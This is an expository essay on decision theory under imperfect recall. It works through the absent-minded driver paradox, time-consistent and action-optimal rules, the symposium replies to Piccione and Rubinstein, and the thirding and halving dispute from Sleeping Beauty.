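# Decision problems with imperfect recall and the value of leaving notes

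## The absent-minded driver and the kinds of forgetting

In a decision problem with imperfect recall, an agent acts more than once and, at some later choice, lacks information it had earlier. Harold Kuhn published the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953, but game theorists mostly neglected imperfect recall for decades. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, returned to it in the simplest case, that of a single agent. Much of their paper concerns an absent-minded driver, now the standard example. They used it to ask what an agent should plan to do when it knows it will forget, and whether it still has reason to follow the plan once it has started acting.

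### The driver's problem

Late at night, a man sits in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to take the motorway and leave it at the second exit. Getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the road, worth 1. When he comes to an exit, he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one. He knows all this while he is still in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that readers who find it hard to believe anyone could lose count at two imagine the seventeenth exit instead. The payoffs are utilities in the economist's sense, meaning that the driver prefers whichever gamble has the higher average payoff.

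Game theorists draw a problem like this as a tree that starts at a single point and branches wherever the agent or chance has a move. Every path through the tree ends in a payoff. The driver's tree has two decision points, one for each exit, and three ends. An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it has to act, and the driver's two exits form one. The agent knows which information set it is in and may have a view about how likely each point in the set is, but its plan can only assign actions to whole sets. The driver must therefore plan the same thing for both exits.

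An agent has perfect recall if at every decision point it knows everything it earlier observed and did. Thompson (1952) gave a similar explanation in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, a RAND working paper that cites Kuhn's then-unpublished work. The exact definition uses what Piccione and Rubinstein call the agent's experience at a decision point, which is the list of information sets it has passed through and actions it has taken, ending with its current information set. Recall is perfect if the agent has the same experience at any two points in the same information set, and imperfect otherwise. Let *d* be the driver's information set, which contains both exits. His experience is *d* at the first exit and *d*, "continue", *d* at the second. These experiences differ, so his recall is imperfect.

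The driver forgets the exits he has passed, but at each exit he remembers the plan he made in the bar. The standard model assumes this memory of the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein list partial memory of one's own strategy among the topics that they think need new frameworks.

### Losing an observation, an action, or one's place

Imperfect recall covers several different kinds of forgetting. One is forgetting an observation. Suppose chance picks left or right with equal probability and the agent sees which. The agent can stop and take 2, or go on to a later point where it must name the side, having forgotten what it saw. Correctly naming left gives 3, correctly naming right gives 4, and a wrong answer loses 6. An agent with a good memory would always go on and would average 3.5. The forgetful agent does best to stop after left, go on after right, and always name right, which averages 3. Piccione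 and Rubinstein have an example with this structure and a best plan of the same shape. The plan recovers part of what the agent loses by forgetting, because the agent goes on only after seeing right and can therefore infer at the later point that it saw right.

An agent can also forget which action it took. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of matching pennies, the game in which two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Bob has to submit his move in advance and then confirm it on the day of the game. If the two moves disagree, he forfeits. On the day, he remembers that he submitted a move but not which one. Without an opponent, forgetting would do him no harm, since he could decide beforehand to play heads both times. But his opponent, Alice, would exploit a fixed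 choice, so forgetting is a real difficulty for him, and the solution is the reverse of the driver's.

The driver is absent-minded, meaning that one run can pass through the same information set twice, so the agent cannot tell whether it has already acted there. In another game in Fox and colleagues' paper, a coin lies heads up and Bob decides whether to turn it over. If he leaves it, he later sees it heads up, cannot remember whether he has had his turn, and decides again. Fox and colleagues reserve the word "forgetfulness" for lost observations and lost outcomes of decisions, and they distinguish it from absentmindedness by the number of rules. The Bob who forgets which move he submitted has one rule for the advance move and another for the day itself, while the absent-minded Bob has a single rule that he may apply twice. Kuhn's definition of a game excluded absentmindedness because it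 allowed no run to meet an information set more than once, but Piccione and Rubinstein included such cases.

None of this requires a medical defect of memory. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver might picture every junction perfectly and still fail to work out that he is at the seventeenth. The information sets represent only which situations the agent can tell apart when it has to act, whatever the cause.

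### The best plan, and where to toss the coin

In the bar, the driver looks for the planning-optimal rule, the one with the highest expected payoff before the trip begins, given the limits of his memory. If he can't randomise, he has only two rules to compare. Always exiting takes him off at the first exit and pays 0, while never exiting takes him to the motel and pays 1. Never exiting is therefore the better rule, but neither rule gets him home, because that requires continuing at the first exit and exiting at the second.

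He can do better with a random rule, which is a fixed probability for each action, drawn afresh at every visit to an information set. (The technical name is a behavioural strategy.) Let *p* be the probability of continuing. Then he leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − *p* and gets 0. He continues once and then leaves with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and gets 4. He continues twice with probability *p*², and gets 1. His expected payoff is

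4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which falls to zero at *p* = 2/3, and the payoff there is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

| Probability of continuing | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A fair coin gives him his best chance of getting home, one in four. He still prefers to continue with probability 2/3, because overshooting gets him the motel, while exiting early gets him nothing. Any value of *p* strictly between 1/3 and 1 beats never exiting. The gain is modest compared with the 4 he would get if his memory were intact. It also depends on the payoffs, because if the motel were worth 2 or more, he could not improve on never exiting.

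A coin helps the driver only if he tosses it at each exit. Suppose he instead tosses it once in the bar to choose between two whole plans, always exit and never exit. Game theorists call a lottery over whole plans a mixed strategy. Its expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed 1. Whichever plan the coin selects, the driver does the same thing at both exits, so he never gets home. If he tosses the coin at each exit, the two tosses can come out differently, which gives him some chance of acting differently at two places he cannot tell apart.

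Bob, who has to confirm his advance move, should randomize once at the outset, unlike the driver. If he tosses a fair coin at each step, the tosses disagree half the time and he forfeits. If he instead tosses once to choose between "heads twice" and "tails twice", Alice cannot predict him and he never forfeits. Kuhn proved that an agent with perfect recall can match the results of any lottery over whole plans by drawing separately at each move. Thompson proved the converse, that only perfect recall guarantees such a match whatever the payoffs. Separate draws do worse than a lottery over whole plans in Bob's game, but they do better in the driver's problem, where they can get him home a quarter of the time and no such lottery can.

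John Isbell had settled in 1957, long before anyone told the story of the driver, when a lone agent can gain by randomising. Piccione and Rubinstein restate his result and supply a proof. In a decision problem without absentmindedness, every random rule has a deterministic rule that pays at least as much. If the problem does have absentmindedness, there are payoffs for the same tree under which some random rule beats every deterministic one. (This concerns a single agent. Against an opponent like Alice, unpredictability is worth having for its own sake.)

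The first half rests on a fact about how probabilities enter the sum. Take one information set and hold behaviour everywhere else fixed. If no run can pass through the set twice, then each path through the tree includes at most one action chosen there, so the probabilities of those actions never multiply one another. The expected payoff is therefore a constant plus a weighted average,

*b*(1)*g*(1) + *b*(2)*g*(2) + … ,

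where *b*(1) is the probability of the first action, *g*(1) is what that action contributes to the payoff, and so on. The agent loses nothing by putting all the weight on the action with the largest contribution. If it does this at each information set in turn, it ends up with a deterministic rule that is no worse than the random one it started from.

The second half uses a path that passes through one information set twice and takes a different action each time. Absentmindedness guarantees such a path because every decision point offers at least two actions. In the driver's tree, it is the path home. Suppose the end of this path has a payoff of 1 and every other end has a payoff of 0. A deterministic rule chooses the same action on both visits, so an agent following one never reaches the end with payoff 1, while an agent that gives every action positive probability sometimes does.

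Absentmindedness puts products such as *p*(1 − *p*) into the payoff, so the best value of *p* can lie strictly between 0 and 1. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example with three indistinguishable choices in a row, where continuing twice and then exiting pays 10 and continuing all the way pays 1. The expected payoff is *p*³ + 10*p*²(1 − *p*), which peaks at about 1.83 when *p* = 20/27, or about 0.74. The best deterministic rule yields 1. The driver's problem is easy to solve because its payoff has one unknown and no power above the square, but larger problems can be much harder. Tewolde and colleagues explain that finding the best plan under imperfect recall means maximising a polynomial in the action probabilities, and that any polynomial maximisation over such probabilities can be rewritten as a decision problem with imperfect recall.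 Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. In their experiments, a widely used commercial solver finished only on tiny cases.

### A forgetful person, or an organisation that cannot talk

Isbell interpreted the decision maker as an organisation whose members want the same thing and act at different moments, though the more obvious reading is psychological, with one person who acts several times and has a limited memory. Each member of the organisation receives instructions, and the strategy is the full set of instructions. The organisation can show imperfect recall because it has to keep the instructions simple, or because its members cannot pass messages to one another. Thompson had made a similar point in 1952. He wrote that a "player" might be a team whose members can neither agree on a common plan between plays nor communicate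 adequately during a play, and that such a team has to randomise move by move.

In another version of the driver's problem, a haulage firm posts a clerk at each of the two exits and gives both the same instructions. Neither clerk knows which exit he is at. When the lorry arrives, the clerk waves it off the motorway or sends it on. The best instruction is still to send it on with probability 2/3, and the firm's expected payoff is still 4/3. Nobody has forgotten anything here, but the clerks do not communicate with each other.

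*A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) is motivated mainly by the card game bridge. Two partners in bridge share a score but hold separate hands, so a theorist can treat them as one player who forgets the first hand when turning to the second. This forgetting makes the game harder to solve. Two-player zero-sum games can be solved in polynomial time when both sides have perfect recall, but solving them is NP-hard without it.

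Designers also sometimes want an agent to forget. Tewolde and colleagues mention AI systems that are tested in simulated environments. The test is informative only if the system cannot distinguish it from real use, so the system must not remember whether it has been in a simulation before. Their other example is a medical system that screens potential blood donors. People may be more willing to tell it about their health if its designers make it delete everything it learns about the people it turns away.

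The choice of reading does not affect the numbers for the plan made in advance, but it begins to matter when the driver reaches an exit. A clerk controls only one exit, whereas the driver may think of himself as deciding for both. Piccione and Rubinstein found that on reaching an exit, the driver seems to have reason to abandon his plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry see no paradox in this.

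Either way, the difficulty depends on a restriction that a real driver would try to get around. He could move a coin from one pocket to the other at the first exit, and a clerk could telephone his colleague. Piccione and Rubinstein grant that in practice people can affect what they remember, but they explicitly assume that the decision maker may not use any external device to keep track of what he would otherwise forget. They say this lets them sidestep the trade-off between having more memory and the resources it requires. The assumption no longer holds for an agent that can leave itself a note, meaning a mark outside its own memory that it may see at a later decision.

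## The conflict between the plan and the choice at the exit

In the bar, the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3. He then comes to an exit, as he expected. If he works out again what to do, allowing for the chance that this is already the second exit, he gets a different answer. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. They did not intend the example to be the centre of their paper, but it got most of the attention. In 1997 the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published the paper with a symposium of replies, whose contributors disagreed about what, if anything, the driver gets wrong.

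### Second thoughts without a coin

The conflict is easiest to see when the driver cannot randomise. His best plan is then never to exit, which takes him to the motel for a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, because the plan takes him past both. Exiting would therefore give him an even chance of ending up in the disastrous area or at home, for an expected payoff of 2. Driving on would still give him a payoff of 1, so he wants to exit.

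Once the driver wants to leave, however, he has a reason to reconsider. A driver who leaves at every exit never reaches the second one, so he must be at the first, where he ought to drive on. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls this an unstable decision problem because whichever act the driver settles on, the other then looks better.

Economists usually explain a change of plan by a change in tastes or by news about how chance has turned out. Neither applies to the driver, because all that has happened since he left the bar is that he has reached the exit, as he knew he would. Piccione and Rubinstein find the case paradoxical because two ordinary principles conflict in it. One is that an agent who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless its information or preferences change. The other is that an agent should always do what has the highest expected payoff, given what it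 believes at the time.

### A new rule at the exit

The conflict remains when the driver has a coin. Let *a* be the probability he assigns, on reaching an exit, to its being the first one. Suppose he can pick a new value of *p* and will follow it from here on. If he is at the first exit, the new rule is worth 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², just as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*. His expected payoff is therefore

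*a*(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − *a*)(4 − 3*p*).

The slope of this expression is 7*a* − 3 − 6*ap*, which falls to zero at

*p* = (7*a* − 3)/(6*a*).

With *a* = 1, the formula gives 2/3, the plan from the bar. Any smaller *a* gives a lower probability of continuing, because the driver may already be at the second exit, which is a reason to turn off. When *a* is below 3/7, the formula turns negative and he should leave. The plan therefore looks best to him only if he is certain that he has not passed an exit, and Piccione and Rubinstein think such certainty is unreasonable.

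We can find *a*, the probability that the driver is at the first exit, by counting visits. A driver who follows the plan reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three of every five exits he reaches are first exits and *a* = 3/5. (Other rules for *a* are possible, and Schwarz's *The Absentminded Driver* (2008) argues that under one of them there is no paradox.) With *a* = 3/5, the driver at an exit maximizes his expected payoff by continuing with probability *p* = 1/3, although in the bar he planned to continue with probability 2/3. As he sees it at the exit, the change raises his expected payoff from 8/5 to 9/5. Seen from the bar, continuing with probability 1/3 gives an expected payoff of only 1, the same as never leaving the motorway.

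He would also want to change from 1/3. A driver who has been following that rule is less likely to have passed the first exit, so his *a* is higher and he wants to continue more often. In general, a driver who has been following *p* has *a* = 1/(1 + *p*). Putting this into the formula shows that he would now prefer to continue with probability 2/3 − *p*/2.

| Rule he has been following | Its payoff seen from the bar | His belief that this is the first exit | Rule he would now prefer |
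|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 32/27 | 9/13 | 4/9 |

Starting from the plan, the driver's preferred probability of continuing moves to 1/3, then to 1/2, then to 5/12, and converges to 4/9, the only value he would not want to change. Piccione and Rubinstein call a rule time-consistent if an agent following it never reaches an information set at which it would prefer a different rule for the rest of the problem. The agent's beliefs at that point must be consistent with the rule it has been following. For the driver, the only time-consistent rule is to continue with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff, judged from the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 36/27 from the plan, the only optimal rule.

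The gap comes from counting the loss at the second exit twice. Suppose the driver raises *p* slightly. At the first exit, driving on instead of leaving gains him 4 − 3*p*, since he then gets whatever the second exit brings. At the second exit, which he reaches on a fraction *p* of his trips, driving on instead of leaving lowers his payoff by 3. When he plans at the bar, the two effects add up to (4 − 3*p*) − 3*p*, or 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at 2/3. When he resets his rule at an exit, he includes both effects in the case where he is at the first exit, because the new rule will also govern the second. He then includes the loss again in the case where he is at the second exit. His total, scaled to a single trip, is (4 − 3*p*) − 3*p* − 3*p*, or 4 − 9*p*, which is zero at 4/9, so he leaves too often.

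Piccione and Rubinstein describe time consistency as a very strong criterion. It presumes that the driver, when he reconsiders his rule at one exit, can commit to whatever he decides there. They admit that he would be naive to count on this commitment if he knows he may reconsider again at the next exit.

### The same conflict elsewhere

With perfect recall, a rule is optimal if and only if it is time-consistent. Absentmindedness breaks this equivalence, and so can ordinary forgetting. In the earlier example, the agent must name left or right from memory, and it plans to stop after left and always name right. Once it sees left, it would rather go on and name left, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein's own example of this structure has the same conflict. They also identify a class of problems in which the equivalence still holds, including those where the agent is not absentminded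 and forgets only which of its own actions it took.

A conflict can also arise when the best plan needs no coin. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the agent first makes the driver's kind of choice, continuing with probability *x* at each of two points it cannot tell apart, and later goes left with probability *y* or right otherwise. Continuing twice and then going left pays 1. Continuing once, turning off at the second point and then going right pays 3. The expected payoff is

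*x*²*y* + 3*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*),

which is highest, at 1, when the agent always continues and always goes left. Once it reaches the first information set, it thinks it equally likely to be at either point. Turning off and then going right would pay 3 half the time, an average of 1.5, so it wants to abandon a deterministic plan that no random rule can beat.

### Controlling one exit only

The driver will want to abandon his plan at the exit only if he maximises his expected payoff there, thinks that he might be at the second exit, and treats his rule for any later exit as something he can change now. Aumann and colleagues deny that he can change that rule now. They agree that the considerations in the bar and at the exit differ, but they find no inconsistency between them.

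Their argument rests on two observations, which Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) quote in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* when answering the symposium. First, the driver at an exit can decide only what he does there. Second, he knows that whatever reasoning leads him to a choice at one exit leads him to the same choice at the other. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other exit as fixed and ask whether he has a better action at this one. A rule is action-optimal if a driver following it never has a better action at an exit.

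Suppose the driver has been following the plan, so that *a* = 3/5, and expects to follow it at the other exit. If he leaves now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second:

(3/5)·0 + (2/5)·4 = 8/5.

If he continues now from the first exit, he comes to the second, where he will leave with probability 1/3 and get 4 or continue with probability 2/3 and get 1. That averages 2. If he continues from the second exit, he gets 1:

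(3/5)·2 + (2/5)·1 = 8/5.

The two acts pay the same, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Tossing the coin as planned is as good as anything else he can do at this exit. (Both figures are above the 4/3 that he expected in the bar. Grove and Halpern, two contributors to the symposium, treat the increase as a puzzle in its own right.)

He is indifferent between continuing and leaving only because he expects to follow the plan at the other exit. If he continues with probability *q* there, the expected payoff from continuing now minus that from leaving is (4 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*). He therefore strictly prefers to continue when *q* is below 2/3 and to leave when it is above 2/3. Only at *q* = 2/3 can he follow the same rule at both exits without wanting to deviate.

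This is clearly the right way for the haulage firm's two clerks to reason. Aumann and colleagues think that the driver is in the same position toward his later self as each clerk is toward the other, and that anything more would be impossible.

### Why the best plan always passes, and worse rules can too

The numerator 4 − 6*q* is also the slope of the planned payoff, and this connection holds well beyond the driver's problem. When a planner shifts a little probability from one action to another at any information set, the planned payoff changes by the sum of the shift's effects at each decision point in the set, weighted by the chance of reaching that point. If the agent's beliefs at the set follow the same weights, this sum is proportional to the difference between the two actions' expected payoffs as the agent judges them on arrival. An agent with these beliefs who prefers another action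 to one the plan uses therefore cannot be following the best plan, because moving a little probability to the preferred action would raise the planned payoff.

A planning-optimal rule is therefore always action-optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this in their original paper, calling the property modified multiself consistency. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by Aumann, Hart and Perry, makes the same point about the driver. The result requires the agent's beliefs to match how often each decision point is visited. If the driver assigned any probability other than 3/5 to being at the first exit, leaving and continuing would no longer have the same expected payoff. The result also requires that if the agent can mistake one point for another, the reverse is true. This fails if someone recognizes the first exit but, at the second, can't tell which exit it is. *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*,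 by Board, relaxes this requirement and constructs a planning-optimal rule that is not action-optimal.

Economists have long analysed agents with changing tastes by treating each information set as a separate self that makes its own choice, an approach that Piccione and Rubinstein trace to Strotz in 1956. If the agent has perfect recall and stable preferences, a rule that no single self can improve is also the best rule overall. This may not hold if the agent forgets. Suppose an agent has to choose left or right twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. The payoff is 2 for two rights, 1 for two lefts and 0 for a mismatch. An agent that always goes left cannot gain by changing either choice alone, although it would do better by changing both.

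Aumann, Hart and Perry have a version with an absent-minded driver, which dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out. There are now three exits, paying 7, 0 and 22 in order, and driving past them all pays 2. The planned payoff is

7(1 − *p*) + 22*p*²(1 − *p*) + 2*p*³ = 7 − 7*p* + 22*p*² − 20*p*³.

If *p* is the probability that the driver continues at each intersection, the rules *p* = 0, *p* = 7/30 and *p* = 1/2 are all action-optimal. The slope of the driver's expected payoff as a function of *p* is zero at 7/30 and 1/2. At *p* = 0 the slope is negative, so a driver who always exits has no reason to continue.

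| Probability of continuing | Payoff seen from the bar | Shape of the planned payoff there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | highest point overall |
| 7/30 | about 6.31 | local minimum |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | local maximum |

The requirement is weak, as the middle row shows. Every nearby rule is better than continuing with probability 7/30, yet a driver who continues with that probability cannot gain by changing what he does at one exit.

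The last row raises a harder question. A driver who continues with probability 1/2 reaches the three exits in the proportions 4 : 2 : 1. When he comes to an exit, he expects

(4/7)·7 + (2/7)·0 + (1/7)·22 = 50/7

if he leaves and the same amount if he continues. That is about 7.14, slightly more than the 7 that a driver who always exits expects. Why should he not switch to the rule with the higher figure? Aumann and colleagues answer that a driver at one exit cannot choose between equilibria by himself. He would need his other visits to switch with him, and because he is absent-minded, he can coordinate them only before he sets off, when always exiting is best.

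dadadarren finds this ad hoc. Even separate people, facing several stable outcomes, might each pick the one that pays most. He also argues that the expected payoff at the exit does no work on this account, since the best plan always passes the test and is always the one the driver should follow. The second point is fair as a description, but it isn't much of an objection. The test at the exit is there to show that the driver has no reason to abandon his plan, and it can do that without also selecting the plan. As for the higher figure, a reader named JBlack points out in the discussion below the post that it averages over decision points. Trips with more exits count for more, so 50/7 is not what the driver can expect from a trip. Per trip, the rule pays 6.5.

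Action-optimality has a more serious limitation when the driver has no coin to toss. If he expects to continue at the other exit, leaving now yields an expected payoff of 2 and continuing yields 1. If he expects to leave at the other exit, he must be at the first, where continuing yields 4 and leaving yields 0. No deterministic rule is therefore action-optimal, not even the best deterministic plan. Aumann and colleagues had supposed that Piccione and Rubinstein would agree that this case is not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the paradox is strongest in this case. They argue that rational choice is always choice from a given set of alternatives, and that nothing guarantees the set includes a coin.

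### Two questions that sort the replies

Piccione and Rubinstein classify the replies by whether the driver has a planning stage before he sets off and by how far he can control his behaviour at later exits. The replies are by Aumann and colleagues, Halpern (*On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*), Battigalli (*Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*) and Gilboa (*A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*).

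| Account | Planning stage | What the driver can change at an exit | Probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time consistency, in Piccione and Rubinstein | Yes | His rule here and at any later exit | 4/9 |
| Halpern | Yes | His whole rule, but only on his first visit | 2/3 |
| Battigalli | Yes | His action here, and his rule wherever the plan would never take him | 2/3 |
| Aumann and colleagues | Yes | His action here | 2/3 |
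| Gilboa | No | His action here | 2/3 |

All the critics in the table recover the plan, but they do not all do so by the same route. Halpern lets the driver reset everything, and denies instead that a driver who is revising his plan could be at the second exit. Revision happens on the first visit or not at all. Then *a* = 1, and the calculation at the exit is the calculation in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to make sense of. Perhaps the driver reasons that he would have changed his plan at the first opportunity, so that if he wants to change it now, this must be the first exit. But if his wish to change the plan tells him where he is, his willingness to keep it should tell him something too, and they see no reason why a driver who confirms his plan should rule out being at the second exit. (Halpern's paper also proposes a model that can express what an agent knows about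 its own strategy.)

Battigalli gives the driver only partial control over later visits. For example, the agent that has just seen left would like to go on and name left, but by then it will have forgotten both what it saw and that it changed its mind. It will name right, as planned, and lose 6, because at the naming point it cannot distinguish this run from one in which it saw right and followed the plan. If the agent instead reaches a point where the plan would never have taken it, it can tell that something has changed and act on a revised instruction. Battigalli proves that every optimal rule is stable under this kind of revision, though some inferior rules are also stable.

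Piccione and Rubinstein accept this account for teams whose members have trouble communicating, but they doubt that an agent unable to pass on information must also be unable to pass on orders. In their example, an officer who can see the battlefield cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery officer but may still be able to tell him to open fire. Similarly, someone may be unable to memorise a long report but still remember what it led him to decide. If an order can get through, the agent who saw left can continue with the instruction to name left. Its average payoff then rises from 3 to 3.5, the same as with perfect memory.

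Gilboa argues that the driver's problem, as Piccione and Rubinstein formulate it, is not a proper decision problem. He says that an information set should never contain two points on the same path, and that decision theory has always implicitly assumed this. He replaces the driver with two agents, neither of whom controls the other. Chance decides, with equal probability, which of them comes to the first exit. An agent who must act does not know whether they are first or second, but knows that they will act only once, so nobody in this game is absent-minded. If both agents follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3.

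The game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Half the time the leaver acts first and the payoff is 0. Otherwise the other agent acts first and drives on, and the leaver then takes the exit home for a payoff of 4. The average is 2, which no rule can give the absent-minded driver. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as a sign that Gilboa has changed the problem. They doubt that anybody would think of himself as two selves, equally likely to act first, each treating the other's behavior as given. More generally, they object that describing the driver as separate agents rules out by definition that he controls what he does at a later exit, which was the point in dispute.

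Unlike these critics, Lipman describes an approach in which the driver keeps control over his later behaviour. At an exit, the driver assumes that he will follow whatever strategy he picks now, both there and at any later exit. Exiting with probability 5/9 is then the only consistent rule. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Lipman and Ken Binmore both give reasons to think that a rule other than the best plan could be reasonable. Accepting such a rule means giving up the principle that an agent without new information should keep to its plan. Lipman also denies that there is a single true way to model how an agent with imperfect recall sees its situation. Binmore thinks the question will stay open until theorists have adequate models of players as algorithms.

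In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), Rabinowicz largely sides with Aumann, Hart and Perry, though by a different analysis. He agrees that the driver evaluates his strategies differently when he reaches an exit, because his circumstances have changed, even though he expected the change. Rabinowicz argues that this new evaluation only appears to give the driver a reason to abandon his strategy. On his view, an agent can rank whole strategies differently at two times without a serious problem of dynamic inconsistency.

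### A program that can replace itself

In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein call Aumann and colleagues' assumptions about what the driver controls possible and even plausible, but see no compelling reason to treat them as the only way to understand the problem. Their original paper had already set out the opposite assumption, that a driver who changes his rule now expects to use the changed rule if he comes to another exit. They found some appeal in both assumptions and thought neither valid in every case. Aumann and colleagues had called the idea of controlling a later exit a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein answer that it would be just as mysterious for the driver to regard a change of action as a single event that is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

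In one variant, the driver can control what happens at later exits without any assumption about his psychology. He has a program that takes the three payoffs and computes the rational rule for continuing or leaving, and he runs it at each exit. After it displays the rule, he has to press Y or N. Y carries out the rule. N replaces the program with one that continues with some stated probability *p*\* at this exit and any later one. One would expect the driver to press Y whatever *p*\* is, since the program he already has computes the rational rule.

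Suppose the program computes 2/3, and the driver believes that he pressed Y at any exit he has already passed. Then *a* = 3/5 and pressing Y is worth 8/5. Pressing N is worth

(8 + 6*p*\* − 9*p*\*²)/5,

which is more than 8/5 whenever *p*\* lies strictly between 0 and 2/3, and reaches 9/5 at *p*\* = 1/3. Pressing Y therefore conflicts with maximising his expected payoff. The only rule for which Y is always the right key is the time-consistent one, exiting with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein do not conclude that the program should compute that rule, since they think it easy to devise some other test that it would fail. One such test would be to offer the driver the plan as a replacement while he is still in the bar.

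In this variant, Aumann and colleagues can no longer object that the driver cannot control the other exit, because pressing N does fix what happens at the next one. But the driver still has no stable reason to press N. Suppose the stated probability is 1/3 and he is disposed to press N. The first program will be gone before he reaches the second exit, so if he has a choice of keys, he must be at the first exit, where N is worth 1. If he presses Y instead, he continues with probability 2/3 and, at the second exit, presses N and leaves with probability 2/3, so Y is worth (2/3)·3 = 2. As in the case without a coin, whichever key he expects to press, the other looks better. A driver who always pressed N would average 1 per trip, while one who always pressed Y would average 4/3.

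In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein say that committing to the plan is obviously the normative rule of behaviour, though they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. One resolution they consider is to give up maximising expected payoff at an information set like the driver's. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, a state of the world is independent of what the agent does. Being at the second exit is not a state in this sense, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first. On this view, the mistake is to use *a* to calculate an expected payoff at all, because *a* depends on the same rule that the driver is using it to choose.

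## Beliefs about where one is, and bets against oneself

To weigh the two exits, the driver needs a value for *a*, the probability that he is at the first one. Counting visits gave 3/5 for a driver who follows the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein describe another method that they also find reasonable, and they have no firm view about which is right. The method he uses affects which bets he should accept. It may also lead him back to the plan, depending on what he thinks his choice at one exit implies about his choice at the other.

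### Counting visits or counting trips

If a driver who continues with probability 1/2 makes the trip 100 times, on average he leaves at the first exit on 50 trips, gets home on 25 and ends up at the motel on 25. He therefore comes to the first exit 100 times and to the second 50 times. Under thirding, he treats all 150 arrivals as equally likely, so *a*, his probability of being at the first exit, is 100/150, or 2/3.

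He could instead use halving, which treats the 100 trips as equally likely and splits each one evenly among its arrivals. The 50 short trips then count fully towards the first exit, and the 50 longer trips count half towards each exit, so *a* is 3/4. For a driver who continues with probability *p*, thirding gives *a* = 1/(1 + *p*) and halving gives *a* = 1 − *p*/2.

Piccione and Rubinstein call thirding consistency and halving Z-consistency, where *Z* is their symbol for the set of complete runs. In any decision problem, thirding gives each point in an information set a probability proportional to the chance of reaching it. Halving takes the complete runs that pass through the set, keeps their initial relative probabilities, and divides each run's probability equally among its visits to the set. If no run can visit the set more than once, both rules reduce to Bayes's rule.

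The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which philosophers usually discuss in the form Adam Elga gave it in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Over many runs of the experiment, about a third of wakings follow heads, so counting wakings gives 1/3, while counting runs gives 1/2 because the coin lands heads in about half of them.

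Halvers also disagree with each other about what Beauty should think if someone then tells her that this is her first waking. Followers of David Lewis say her confidence in heads should rise to 2/3, while double halvers say it should stay at 1/2. The dispute continues. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty has dreams. Her confidence in heads is 1/2 while she is dreaming, but falls below 1/2 once she updates on being woken today. Ackermans derives this using only principles that Lewis's followers accept.

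### A bet that a halver takes

Piccione and Rubinstein show that halving exposes an agent to "a sort of money pump". Chance goes left or right with equal probability. The agent passes through its information set once after left and twice after right. On each visit, someone offers it a bet that wins 1.1 if chance went left and loses 1 if chance went right. A halver thinks left and right equally likely, expects to gain 0.05, and accepts. But it accepts twice after right, so over the whole run it is equally likely to win 1.1 or lose 2, and it loses 0.45 on average. A thirder gives left a probability of only 1/3, expects to lose 0.3, and declines.

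This tells against halving only if the agent values each bet on its own. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a post on his blog, Schwarz considers a bet that gains Beauty $60 after heads and costs her $40 at each waking after tails. Suppose she is a halver, and she assumes that whatever she does now she will also do at the other waking. If she accepts, she expects to lose $80 in all after tails, so the bet is worth

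(1/2)·60 − (1/2)·80 = −10

and she declines it. Schwarz thinks that Beauty should not reason like this, because she should go by what her decision causes and not by how welcome the news of it would be. But his example makes it hard to blame her beliefs alone for a bad bet.

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer describes the natural way to settle what Beauty should believe: one turns the problem into a decision, works out what each candidate belief recommends, and asks whether the recommendation is reasonable. The result depends on how one gets from beliefs to actions, and philosophers disagree about that too.

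### Expectations that rise without news

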